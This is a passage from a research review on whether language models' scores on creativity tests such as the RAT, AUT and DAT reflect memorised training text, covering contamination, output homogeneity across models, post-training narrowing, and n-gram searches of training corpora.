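"Black" fits two of the three words, making "blackberry" and "blackbird", but "blackprint" isn't a word. A solver has to reject "black" and keep looking, but a model that has memorized the puzzle with its answer can skip the search.

Even a model that searches for the answer instead of recalling it is finding links that already exist, since "blueprint", "blueberry" and "bluebird" are all in the dictionary. A high RAT score can show that a model is good at finding where familiar associations overlap, but not that it has new ideas, however well researchers guard against contamination.

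Researchers could separate the two kinds of memory by changing one cue so that the answer changes too. For example, the answer to "market, berry, bird" is "black". A model that recalls the published answer, "blue", from the two unchanged cues would get this wrong, while a model that uses all three cues should score about as well as it did on the original items. Testing people on both versions could show whether the altered items are harder.

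Another option is to replace the words with pictures, so the wording of a published item can't give the answer away. *CREATE*, a visual RAT from October 2026, does this with 155 puzzles. (It shares its name with an unrelated test described below.) People tried 80 of them. At least one person and at least one of eleven models solved 30, only people solved 26, only models solved nine, and no person or model solved 15. But a model can also fail because it misreads a picture, so its failures don't show that it relies on memorised answers when the cues are words.

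### Following models through training

In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied how RAT performance develops during training. They used copies of Pythia and OLMo, two families of openly released models, saved at many points in training. The Pythia models had 70 million to 12 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens of text. OLMo 3 had 7 billion parameters and learned from 5.9 trillion tokens.

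Half-trained models rarely follow instructions, so the researchers didn't ask them to write an answer. They gave each model the question $x$ and calculated how likely it was to continue with a particular word $w$. If the word consists of $N$ tokens, and $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given everything before it, then:

$$\log P(w \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i$$

For example, a word made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 has a probability of 0.1. The researchers calculated this probability for all 144 answers in the published set, so for each item they could compare the correct word with 143 wrong ones. The measure can detect when a model gives the right word a slightly higher probability, long before the model would write it.

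The models did poorly. For "rocking, wheel, high", the answer is "chair", but "rock" was the most likely of the 144 words, apparently because it repeats part of a cue. For "way, ground, weather", the models preferred words such as "snow" and "sky" to the correct answer, "fair". For "print, berry, bird", they favoured words for fruit and colours. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues conclude that the models favour words that often occur near the cues over the one word that links all three. They infer this from the words the models ranked highest, and did not count how often those words occur near the cues in the training text.

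These results are evidence against memorised answers, at least in these models. If a model had memorised "print, berry, bird" together with the answer "blue", then "blue" should have been far ahead of other words. The models had instead learned which words tend to go together, and on the RAT the most obvious associations usually lead to wrong answers.

But the researchers plot results for only three of the 144 items and give no overall score. They also tested mainly base models, which have not been trained to answer questions and are far weaker than current chatbots. OLMo 2, an earlier model, came to prefer "blue" for the third item by the end of training. Its post-trained version preferred "chair" to "rock" for the first item, and the researchers say it preferred the correct word on most items.

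They also turned the DAT into a recognition task. Each model saw ten words and had to pick three that differed greatly from each other. The researchers calculated how much of the total probability went to the ten most varied of the 120 possible groups of three. Random choice would give them 10/120, or about 8%. The models gave them roughly that share both at the start and at the end of training, so they had mostly learned to repeat words from the list, with little preference for words that differed from each other.

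On one list, OLMo 3 became more likely to pick the most varied group, "female, chalk, vegetable", as training went on, while the Pythia models did not. The researchers attribute this difference to OLMo 3's much larger training set. That is plausible, but one list is weak evidence, and the models also differ in design.

### Chains of associations

Some researchers have built association tests with no answer key to memorise. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* introduces the Parallel Association Chain Evaluation (PACE), which starts from 110 seed words, such as "rainbow", "adze" and "anxiety". The model names three words it associates with the seed, then extends each pair into a chain of 20 words. Each new word should relate only to the one before it. A program scores the chain by how far each word is from all the earlier ones:

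$$A_{\text{chain}} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{1}{i-1}\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} d(w_i,w_j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of words and $d$ is semantic distance. For example, suppose the chain "rock, pebble, beach" has invented distances of 0.3 between the first two words, 0.5 between the last two and 0.7 between the first and last. "Pebble" scores 0.3, "beach" scores 0.6 (the average of 0.7 and 0.5), and the chain scores 0.45 (the average of 0.3 and 0.6).

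Across 30 models, PACE rankings correlated at .74 with a site's creative writing ranking, which is based on users' votes, and at .66 with the site's overall ranking. The researchers also compared models with people who had made chains for an earlier study. Four leading models scored about the same as ordinary Americans but lower than professional actors. People also linked words in more varied ways, including by sound.

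*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* retested PACE and again found strong correlations with creative writing, from .71 to .76 on three rankings. After adjustment for general ability, the correlations fell to between .30 and .52, and one was no longer significant. PACE scores were almost unrelated to how much a model's answers varied when it was asked the same open-ended question repeatedly.

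As with the CDAT, probably nobody has published the answers, but a model can still build them from common associations. One example chain in the retest runs from "beach" to "sand", "hourglass", "time", "clock" and "alarm". Each step is familiar, but "alarm" is far in meaning from "beach". As on the DAT, unrelated words could also score very well.

### Paths between real people and things

Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) do check the links. In their test, CREATE, models must connect real people, films, genes and other things through chains of facts. They built its 931 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and made sure each had at least one solution. For one question, models had to find different ways of connecting the French director Jean-Pierre Jeunet with someone nominated for the European Film Award for best animated feature. One model answered that Jeunet directed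 *Micmacs*, whose cast included Yolande Moreau, who voiced a character in the nominated film *Mia and the Migoo*.

A path gets no credit if any of its facts is false. Otherwise its quality $f$ depends on its weakest link, and a link is weak if many others share it. Being someone's stepfather is a strong link, for example, while being from the same large country is a weak one. The researchers then score the whole set of paths:

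$$s = \sum_{i} \gamma^{\,i-1} f(u_i)\,\min_{j<i} d(u_i,u_j)$$

Each path $u_i$ adds less to the total if it resembles one already counted, and $\gamma$ makes later paths add less. A program orders the paths to make the total as high as it can. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a first path of quality 4 and a second of quality 3 at a distance of 0.5 from the first score $4 + 0.9 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 5.35$.

GPT-5 averaged 12.0 on this scale, Gemini 3 Pro 10.4 and the older Claude 3 Haiku 3.7. GPT-5 led partly because it gave about 19 valid and true paths per question, while Gemini gave six. Few of the paths were distinctive. When Wadhwa and colleagues compared the best paths with a pool of all the models' answers, the average distance to the nearest answer was only 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

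Another language model judged the quality and truth of the paths. On 75 examples, its quality ratings correlated at .67 with the average of two researchers' ratings, close to the .70 correlation between the two researchers. It was less reliable on truth. In a check, only about half of the links it rejected were false, so some models probably lost points for correct answers.

CREATE comes closer than the RAT to testing for new combinations. A model has to recall every fact in a path, but it may be the first to put them together. Jeunet's link to *Micmacs* is in any filmography, while the full path to *Mia and the Migoo* may not be written down anywhere. The researchers can't be sure, because they compared paths with other models' answers, not with the training text. The test also accepts only true statements, so it measures how well a model finds existing connections, not whether it can think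 of something that doesn't exist yet.

### Practising a word game

If a model gets better at the RAT without seeing any RAT items, memorised answers can't easily explain the improvement. Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, tested this with Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words and teammates guess the targets. "Ocean", for example, could be a clue for "tide", "wave" and "salt". The researchers trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on 3,680 exercises in giving clues and guessing. The reward was the share of target words guessed, minus the share of non-target words guessed, minus the share of guesses that weren't on the board. If the model guessed three of four targets and one of five non-targets, and all its guesses were on the board, the reward was $0.75 - 0.20 = 0.55$.

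They then tested the models on other tasks. In the table, the first number in each cell is from before training and the second is from after.

| Test | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAT, share correct | 5.5% → 5.9% | 11.4% → 12.5% | 34.3% → 35.1% |
| AUT, creativity rating | 2.50 → 2.50 | 2.86 → 2.93 | 3.37 → 3.35 |
| DAT, average spread of meaning | 0.552 → 0.542 | 0.538 → 0.528 | 0.584 → 0.589 |
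| DAT, distinct words as a share of all words in 100 lists | 20% → 10% | 16% → 11% | 26% → 28% |

Deshpande and colleagues describe the largest model's gains as modest but consistent, since it improved on 20 of 23 measures. The reported RAT percentages would fit a set of 271 items, in which case the largest model went from 93 correct answers to 95, a difference that could easily be chance. The RAT is also one of the tasks most like Codenames, so the training should have helped most there.

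The researchers did not train a comparison model on a task unrelated to word association, so even the small gains could have come from general practice at reasoning or from learning to follow the required format.

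## Different models giving the same answers

Companies train their language models separately, but on much of the same public text. If models answer creativity tests with patterns that are frequent in that text, their answers should resemble each other more than people's answers do, even when each one gets a high originality score. For example, if 50 models all suggested weighing a brick to see how fast a cellar is drying, judges who read one answer at a time might give each full marks, although all 50 answers contain the same idea. Researchers have to compare the answers with each other to detect this resemblance, known as homogeneity.

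### Seven models and 102 people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three creativity tests to 22 models and to 102 people recruited online. Their main comparison uses one model from each of seven companies, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 70B, because models from the same company might be unusually alike. Two of the tests were the DAT and the AUT, and the AUT's objects were a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and trousers. In the third, Forward Flow, the test-taker starts from a word such as "candle" and gives the next word that comes to mind, then the next, until there are about 20. Its score is calculated with the same formula as a PACE chain's.

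Wenger and Kenett compared pairs of models and pairs of people. For each question, they joined all of a test-taker's answers into one string of text, computed an embedding for each string and measured the semantic distance between the two embeddings in a pair. The effect size in the table is the difference between the average distances for model pairs and human pairs, divided by their pooled standard deviation.

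| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people | Effect size for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUT | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| DAT | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

On the Alternative Uses Task (AUT), the models scored almost the same as people for originality, but the models' lists of uses were much more similar to one another than people's lists were, and had many more words in common.

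Surprisingly, models from the same company gave answers that differed almost as much as those from unrelated models. On a set of ten objects, the answers from five Llama models were an average of 0.441 apart, compared with 0.445 for the seven unrelated models.

Models' answers might also look alike because models phrase things alike. Wenger and Kenett reworded the AUT instructions until the models' uses were about as short as people's, and used that version in the main comparison. As a stricter check, they compared only one-word uses. The average distance was then 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, and the effect size halved to 1.1. Phrasing may therefore explain part of the gap, but the gap is still large among one-word uses.

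The instructions probably made the gap look wider, because they asked people for "creative uses" but asked the models for "uses". When the researchers told the models to be as "novel, original, and bold as possible" and promised them $200 for the highest score, the average distance rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below people's 0.738.

### Newer models are more alike

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, made the same kind of comparison with 68 models from 12 companies, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used ten AUT objects and 100 open-ended requests taken from real chatbot conversations. They sorted the models into nine groups by release date and, within each group, compared only models from different companies. On the AUT, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the oldest group to below 0.40 in the newest. On the chatbot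 requests, it fell only slightly, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

To check that companies with many models weren't driving the trend, the researchers recalculated it 1,000 times, each time using one randomly chosen model per company from each group. The trend was downward every time. However, each model answered each question only once, and the researchers have not yet checked the effect of answer length. Some of the change may come from newer models laying out their answers in the same way.

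A mix of models still gives a narrower range of ideas than people do. Moon and colleagues took lists of uses for a brick from 66 models, using data from Patel's project, and compared them with people's lists. On average, people's lists went outside the common clusters of ideas by about 1.5 standard deviations more than the models' lists did. When GPT-5-mini was the only model, the gap was about 1.2 standard deviations. The two figures come from different samples, but using 66 models clearly didn't close the gap.

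Models leave out human ideas that are at least as original as those that resemble their own. Moon and colleagues measured how far each human list lay from the models' lists to test whether models agree because they give the good answers and omit the bad ones. Judges rated the human lists farthest from GPT-5-mini's about as original as the others. For the brick, they rated the lists farthest from those of the 66 models slightly more original (standardised slope .17).

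### The same idea or similar wording

Distances between whole lists don't reveal how often two answers contain the same idea. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* comes closer to this, though it compares repeated runs of one model rather than different models. Its researchers asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a single unusual use, 50 times for each of five objects, and compared the answers with those of 109 people. They calculated a diversity ratio:

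$$\rho = \frac{1-\kappa_{\text{model}}}{1-\kappa_{\text{people}}}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the average similarity between two answers for the same object, on a scale from 0 to 1. A ratio of 1 means a model's answers are as varied as people's. The average similarity was 0.874 for Claude's answers and 0.600 for people's, so Claude's ratio is 0.126/0.400, or about 0.32. The figure in the table is slightly lower because the researchers calculated a ratio for each object and then averaged the five ratios.

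They also used a language model to group answers that described the same use. In that version, $\kappa$ is the chance that two answers express the same idea.

| How the researchers measured similarity | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Same underlying use | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

Most pairs of answers probably expressed different ideas, but repetition was common. Claude's ratio was 0.72, and the denominator can't be more than 1, so at least 28% of the pairs of its answers for an object gave the same use.

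The comparison was a little unfair to the models. People listed up to six uses per object and the researchers picked one at random, while a model had to give only one use each time. People tend to start with familiar uses, so their first answers alone would probably have overlapped more.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, warn that embeddings can exaggerate homogeneity. They re-examined a 2025 paper in which Liwei Jiang and colleagues described language models as an "Artificial Hivemind". Jiang's team treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign that answers had converged. Schaeffer's team found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also passed this threshold, largely because both answers responded to the same request in a similar style. The pairs in Jiang's data passed it two to three times as often, so some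 of the repetition is real. But unlike Wenger and Kenett, Jiang's team had no human answers to compare with the models' answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues also used a language model to label the ideas in 750 metaphors for time, written by 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so the figure would be lower for most topics. Comparing time to a river is also old and common, so the models may plausibly have learned it from the same training text. But many people would also say "river", and without a human sample we can't tell whether models say it more often.

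### Post-training narrows answers too

Models can give similar answers without having stored the same ones, because post-training can make a model favour one answer even when it knows many others. In an experiment in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), the digit 3 made up 94.5% of a model's answers over 200 runs, far from the mix of digits the researchers wanted, even though the model must have known the other nine. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes part of this narrowing to the people who rate answers during post-training, who tend to prefer familiar text.

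In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the loss of variety in answers from Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released copies from each stage of training. They collected 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, which included story writing but no standard creativity tests. Two post-trained versions kept only 38% and 34% of the base model's variety in meaning. A third group of models, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, kept 93%.

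On the story task, the first two versions used a wider range of words than the base model, but their stories were more alike. A language model judge chose their stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. The models that skipped the earlier stages kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but the judge chose their stories in only about half of the comparisons.

Some of the lost variety had no value. On one set of programming problems, only 38% of the loss came from correct answers becoming more alike, and the rest came from a drop in wrong answers. Many of a base model's varied answers to the AUT might likewise make no sense.

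The training data may also explain why models from different companies agree. The Olmo version that kept 38% was trained on answers from just two other models, while the version that kept 34% was also trained on answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If GPT-4 invents a use for a brick and that answer ends up in another model's training data, the second model can recall GPT-4's idea.

Fortier, Chen and West (*Is Convergence Inevitable?*, 2026) argue that post-training mostly brings out preferences that the base model already has. They asked three base models to complete a metaphor about each of five topics. With a plain prompt, the answers were fairly varied. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the prompt to imitate a chatbot, the answers narrowed sharply. Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85%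 and 76%. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but their most common comparisons for nostalgia and hope differed.

This is the best evidence here that shared text produces shared answers, since none of the three models had been post-trained. But base models' training text can include chatbot conversations, so the friendly opening may have prompted them to imitate a chatbot's usual answers. Fortier and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge.

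They also tried to teach Llama new metaphors by adding examples to a small post-training set. One example of a comparison the model already favoured raised that comparison's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. After one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river. The model needed five to seven copies of an unlikely metaphor to pick it up. Post-training can therefore add a new preference, but a single example mostly strengthens one the model already has.

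In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that frequency alone did not predict convergence, contrary to the simplest version of the shared-text explanation, in which models converge on whatever is most frequent in the text they share. The context in which an answer appears may matter more. A comparison that is rare overall could be common on pages that list metaphors, and a rare use for a brick could be common on pages that list uses for bricks.

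Models probably give similar answers on the AUT because of both pretraining and post-training. Patel's trend doesn't show which stage has changed, because newer models differ in their training text, their post-training and how much they have learned from other models. Repeating Wenger and Kenett's AUT comparison on base models from several companies would help separate the effects of the two stages, if the researchers removed nonsense answers first.

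### Getting variety back

If a model can produce more answers than it usually gives, a different request might bring them out. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each. A program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The method relies on models being better at describing a range of answers than at choosing from it.

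Asking for probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with asking for as many answers as possible, on a set of simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers when asked for a plain list and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92.4% with the plain list and 93.8% with probabilities. With a single answer, coverage was 6%, so most of the gain seems to come from asking for more answers.

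Asking a model to play different characters can also make its answers more varied. *Ex Ante Evaluation* gave the models 32 personality profiles in turn. Claude's diversity ratio on the AUT, measured with embeddings, rose from 0.31 to 0.74, and Gemini's from 0.65 to 0.77. GPT-5.4's stayed at about 0.5. Raising the temperature increased the ratio for all three models, but none matched people on the AUT in the personality experiment.

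Better instructions can also make individual ideas more original without making models differ much from each other. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried 25 kinds of prompt on five models with 81 design problems. Short requests for wild or unconventional ideas increased novelty more than elaborate instructions based on creativity methods for people did. But the five models still proposed similar solutions, most of them involving digital technology.

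Eleven of these problems were classic tasks from creativity research. On those, the models gave more ideas, but the ideas were less novel and less varied. Carichon and colleagues take this as a sign that the models reuse familiar patterns from training. The result is consistent with recall, but classic tasks may also be simpler and invite more obvious answers.

Other researchers change the model itself. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several training methods that reward unusual answers or keep rare, high-quality ones in the training data. *CreativityNeuro* describes a method that needs no further training. It finds the weights that matter for prompts such as "Surprise me" but not for those such as "Be precise", and makes them larger.

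The researchers tried this on six small open models. On the DAT, the average share of a model's answers made up by its ten most common words fell by 10.2 percentage points, from 25.5%. On the AUT, human raters found the altered models' uses more original, by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, but less useful. The answers remained almost as alike as before, with similarity falling by only 2.4% within a model and 3.3% between models.

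One of the best-rated uses from an unaltered model was turning a book into an eco-friendly planter, which follows the same template as the brick planter. An altered model suggested hollowing out a book and fitting it with tuned bars to make a giant marimba, which is more surprising but also follows a template, "turn the X into a musical instrument."

### Varied answers can be recalled too

Even if one of these methods made models' answers as varied as people's, that wouldn't show that the models were generating new ideas. Rare memorised uses can also be varied, as can the randomly drawn nouns that score so well on the DAT. Asking for 100 answers instead of one may just produce less common memorised answers, and asking a model to answer as an anxious introvert may produce different memorised ones.

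The variety in people's answers also comes partly from memory, since they report already knowing more than half of the uses they list. But people have different memories to draw on, whereas models have learned from much the same text.

The gap in variety that Wenger and Kenett found between people's and models' answers is good evidence that models have much in common, but it doesn't show what share of their answers the models recalled. Even if every person only recalled uses and every model only made new combinations, the people's answers could still be more varied, because the models would be combining the same material, often with similar training in which combinations to prefer.

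## Searching the training text for the answers

The most direct way to find out whether a model recalled a use for a brick is to search its training text for that use. Outsiders can't do this for GPT-4, Claude or Gemini, because their developers haven't published the training text. Researchers instead study models whose training text is public, mainly Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. These models are far weaker than the chatbots that outscored people on the AUT, so the results may not apply to those chatbots.

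### Finding a phrase in trillions of words

The largest OLMo 2 model learned from 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Reading all of it for every phrase would be hopelessly slow, so researchers first build an index called a suffix array. A program lists every position in the text and sorts the positions alphabetically by the words that follow. Suppose the whole training text were "use a brick to hold books or use a brick to crack nuts". The sorted list would begin like this:

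| Entry | Starts at word | Text from there on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | a brick to crack nuts |
| 2 | 2 | a brick to hold books or use… |
| 3 | 6 | books or use a brick to… |
| 4 | 10 | brick to crack nuts |
| 5 | 3 | brick to hold books or use… |
| 6 | 12 | crack nuts |

Sorting puts all the occurrences of a phrase next to each other. To find "brick to", the program looks at the middle entry in the list, checks whether the phrase comes before or after it alphabetically, discards the half that can't contain the phrase and repeats. It finds the phrase at entries 4 and 5, so the phrase occurs twice. Each step halves the list, so searching 4.6 trillion positions takes about 42 steps.

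The index is also useful for phrases that aren't in the text. "Brick to hold pens" would belong between entries 5 and 6. Comparing it with those two neighbours shows that "brick to hold" occurs in the text but is never followed by "pens". One lookup therefore finds the longest match that starts at a given word.

*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) introduced RAVEN, a set of tests that compares a model's output with its training text and uses new human writing as a baseline. GPT-2 and three smaller models repeated short runs of words from the training text more often than people did, but repeated runs of more than six words less often. GPT-2 did occasionally copy passages of over 1,000 words.

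Later researchers have mostly used the same basic measure, n-gram novelty, which is the share of a text's runs of n consecutive words that do not occur in a reference body of text. The answer "Hold books upright with a brick" has two five-word runs, "hold books upright with a" and "books upright with a brick". If only one occurred in the training text, the answer's five-word novelty would be 0.5.

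### Solving problems with everyday objects

The study with the task most similar to the AUT is *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which gave OLMo and Pythia models 250 problems from the MacGyver dataset. Each problem describes a situation and some common objects, which the model has to use in unusual ways to reach a goal. Unlike the AUT, the task has a practical aim, so an answer can fail.

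Each model answered each problem once. The researchers searched each model's own training text, including OLMo's post-training text, for runs of words from that model's answers. GPT-4o rated the quality of each answer from 1 to 5, with points for using only the objects provided, respecting their physical limits and solving the problem. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at .62.

Unseen wording alone is a poor goal, since gibberish is full of word runs that nobody has written. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore define novelty as the harmonic mean of originality $o$ (the n-gram novelty) and quality $q$, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

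$$\text{novelty} = \frac{2\,o\,q}{o+q}$$

For example, an answer with an originality of 0.5 and a quality of 0.8 scores $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 / 1.3 = 0.62$. Gibberish with an originality of 0.95 and a quality of 0.1 scores only 0.18, although their ordinary average is 0.53.

For comparison, the researchers scored the dataset's reference solutions, which they treat as average human writing. The table shows the results for five-word runs. The last column averages the scores of individual answers, so it differs slightly from the result of applying the formula to the other two columns.

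| Source of the solutions | Share of five-word runs not in OLMo's training text | Quality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 0.601 | 0.908 | 0.728 |
| OLMo-7B (base model) | 0.520 | 0.458 | 0.434 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct (post-trained) | 0.559 | 0.620 | 0.560 |

Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that the models' solutions are less novel than the references, which is true on their definition of novelty because it counts quality as well as new wording. Most of the gap comes from quality. The post-trained model's wording was almost as new as the references' wording. If its solutions had kept that wording but matched the references in quality, they would have scored about 0.69, against 0.72 for the references.

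Even the reference solutions shared 40% of their five-word runs with the training text. Most of these shared runs are probably ordinary English, such as "to the end of the", so a five-word match is not good evidence that anyone copied an idea. The share of runs not found in the training text depends heavily on their length. For the reference solutions, it was 0.359 for four-word runs and 0.803 for six-word runs. It also depends on the size of the training text, and was 0.748 when the researchers searched Pythia's training text, which is much smaller than OLMo's.

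The researchers also tested two other tasks, but the results are harder to interpret because of the reference texts. In lines of poetry by the post-trained model, 70.5% of five-word runs were not found in OLMo's training text, compared with 35.8% in the references. The reference lines came from poetry websites and Reddit, so some of them may have been in the training text, in which case the search would find every word of them. For children's stories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the references, so there was no human baseline.

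Asking for new ideas didn't help with the object problems. When the researchers explained their definition of novelty to the post-trained model and asked for original solutions, the unseen share fell from 0.559 to 0.524 and quality fell from 0.620 to 0.548. They also listed the concepts in the model's previous solutions and forbade it to reuse them. Quality fell to 0.555, and the researchers suspect many of the answers no longer made sense. A model that can produce many different solutions should do better under such a ban, but OLMo-7B was already weak at these problems.

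These figures are from the paper's first version, from April 2025. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, the October revision, has updated results, more open models and better judgements of quality.

The method would be hard to apply to the AUT itself because the answers are often only about three words long. A three-word answer contains no five-word runs, and almost any sensible three-word phrase will occur somewhere in trillions of words.

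### The Creativity Index

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, asked how much of a text could be pieced together from snippets already on the web. They suspected that language models seem creative largely because the people who wrote the web were creative. Their Creativity Index counts words rather than runs. For a minimum length $L$, a word in text $x$ counts as unique if no run of $L$ or more words that includes it occurs in the reference text. The index adds up the share of unique words over a range of lengths:

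$$\text{Creativity Index}(x) = \sum_{n \ge L} \text{uniq}(x,n)$$

Suppose the first six words of a ten-word sentence appear together on a web page, and no other run of five or more words from the sentence appears anywhere. With a minimum match length of five, the last four words are unique, so the share of unique words is 0.4. The share is the same at a minimum length of six and rises to 1 at seven, because no seven-word run matches. The sentence's n-gram novelty at a length of five is 0.67, higher than the 0.4 share, because four of its six five-word runs are unseen.

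Lu and colleagues developed a method called DJ Search to calculate the index quickly. It finds the longest match on the web starting at each word of the text and reuses the result for the next word. If words 3 to 9 occur together on the web, words 4 to 9 must too, so the program only has to check whether that match extends to word 10. It therefore needs at most two lookups per word of the text.

DJ Search can also find near matches. If a run of words has no exact match, the program compares it with passages in the most similar documents, using the distances between word embeddings. A paraphrase that replaces most words with close synonyms can therefore count as a match.

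The researchers searched 900 million web documents for the wording of novels, poems and speeches by people and by five models, including ChatGPT and OLMo Instruct. When they counted only exact matches, people's index was higher than the models' by 52.2% for novels, 31.1% for poems and 115.3% for speeches, an average of 66.2%. For novels, the gap grew to 102.5% when they also counted near matches, which suggests that some of the models' new wording was close paraphrase. Telling ChatGPT to "be bold and creative" made no significant difference.

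Models' matches also came from fewer documents. Lu and colleagues looked for the smallest set of documents that would bring the share of unique words in a text below half. That set averaged 13.4 documents for a model's text and 41.2 for a person's. So a model's text is more likely to closely resemble an existing page, although the researchers caution that an overlap doesn't prove the model memorised a particular document.

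The human texts were published novels, well-known poems and famous speeches, whereas most people who take the AUT are students or volunteers recruited online. A model's wording could be much less original than a professional novelist's and still be more original than the average person's. The index also measures how people and models write at length, and a person with a dull style can still think of an original use for a brick.

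Lu and colleagues used a different approach for GPT-4 because its training text was newer than the web collection and included private material. They compared its novels with text generated by three other models, and human writing scored 30.3% higher on the index than GPT-4's. This is further evidence that models write alike, but it doesn't show what in GPT-4's novels came from its training text.

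### Why two searches disagree about post-training

Lu and colleagues found that post-training made models' wording less original, lowering the Creativity Index by an average of 30.1% for three models, including OLMo. But Padmakumar and colleagues found that post-training made OLMo-7B's wording more original on all three of their tasks.

Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because Lu's team searched the web at large, while Padmakumar's team searched the model's own training text. A stock phrase that a chatbot often uses could be common on the web but rare in the text this model was trained on. Such a phrase would lower the model's score in a web search but hardly affect it in a search of the training text.

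This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. Much of OLMo's training text also comes from the web, so the two collections probably overlap a lot. The teams used different writing tasks and formulas, and Padmakumar's team had only one pair of models to compare. Since both teams tested a version of OLMo, researchers could test the explanation by scoring the same answers against both collections.

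The right place to check whether a model recalled an idea is its own training text, because a model can't recall a page it never learned from. A web search shows whether anyone had published the idea before. It can be wrong about recall in either direction, because the pages searched may include some that the model never saw and leave out some that it did.

Lu and colleagues' index also dropped much less, by 8.9%, when near matches counted. Post-training therefore seems to have pushed the models towards familiar phrasing more than familiar content. Lu and colleagues suggest that the models learned a style that raters like.

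### New wording and new ideas

All these searches look for matching wording, but the question about the AUT is whether the idea is new. Suppose a model suggests "hold books upright with a brick". Its training text might include a page about using bricks as bookends, which is the same idea, but contain neither of the answer's five-word runs. The answer would then have an n-gram novelty of 1, the highest possible, even if the model had learned the idea from that page. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses such paraphrases.

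A search can also wrongly flag a new idea as copied. AUT answers often don't name the object because the question already does, so a familiar phrase can describe a new use. For example, "Weigh it every day to see how much water it has lost" might appear word for word on a page about curing ham. A search for those words alone would report the sentence as copied, even though applying it to a brick in a flooded cellar could be a new combination.

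The examples in this table are invented, and the labels are assumptions about what a training text might contain.

| | The wording is in the training text | The wording is not in the training text |
|---|---|---|
| **The idea is there for bricks** | "Use it to hold the door open" | "Hold books upright with a brick" |
| **The idea is not there for bricks** | "Weigh it every day to see how much water it has lost" | "Leave a brick in the flooded cellar and track its weight as the room dries" |

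An originality score should distinguish new ideas from old ones, whereas n-gram novelty only distinguishes new wording from old. Template filling is a harder case, because a suggestion to turn a brick into a planter may differ from the training text only in having "brick" where the text has "boot" or "teapot". Searching the training text for "into a planter" and listing the objects that come before it would reveal the template.

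### What professional writers thought of new wording

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested how well n-gram novelty predicts what expert readers find creative. They recruited 26 professional writers to read 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and 50 passages that OLMo and OLMo 2 had written from summaries of the same stories. In a smaller follow-up, writers read five passages by GPT-5 and five by Claude 4.1. The writers made 8,618 judgements of short expressions. An expression counted as creative if the writer found that it made sense by itself, fitted the passage and was original.

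The researchers used the training text to calculate how predictable each word was from the words before it, instead of counting word sequences that never appear in the text. An expression got a high novelty score if its words rarely follow each other in the training text. An increase of one standard deviation in this score nearly doubled the odds that a writer would call the expression creative.

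But writers found only about 9% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty creative. A low share is expected, because they found only 7% of all expressions original. Stronger evidence against using n-gram novelty to measure creativity is that about a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty. One example is "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers". Its words are all common and follow each other naturally, but a writer admired the metaphor in its context.

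GPT-5's phrase "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" was very unusual, but a writer thought it didn't fit the passage. More generally, the more unusual the two OLMo models' wording was, the less likely it was to fit, whereas unusual wording in the human stories fitted as well as ordinary wording. Pushing a model towards unseen phrases may therefore produce more nonsense rather than more ideas.

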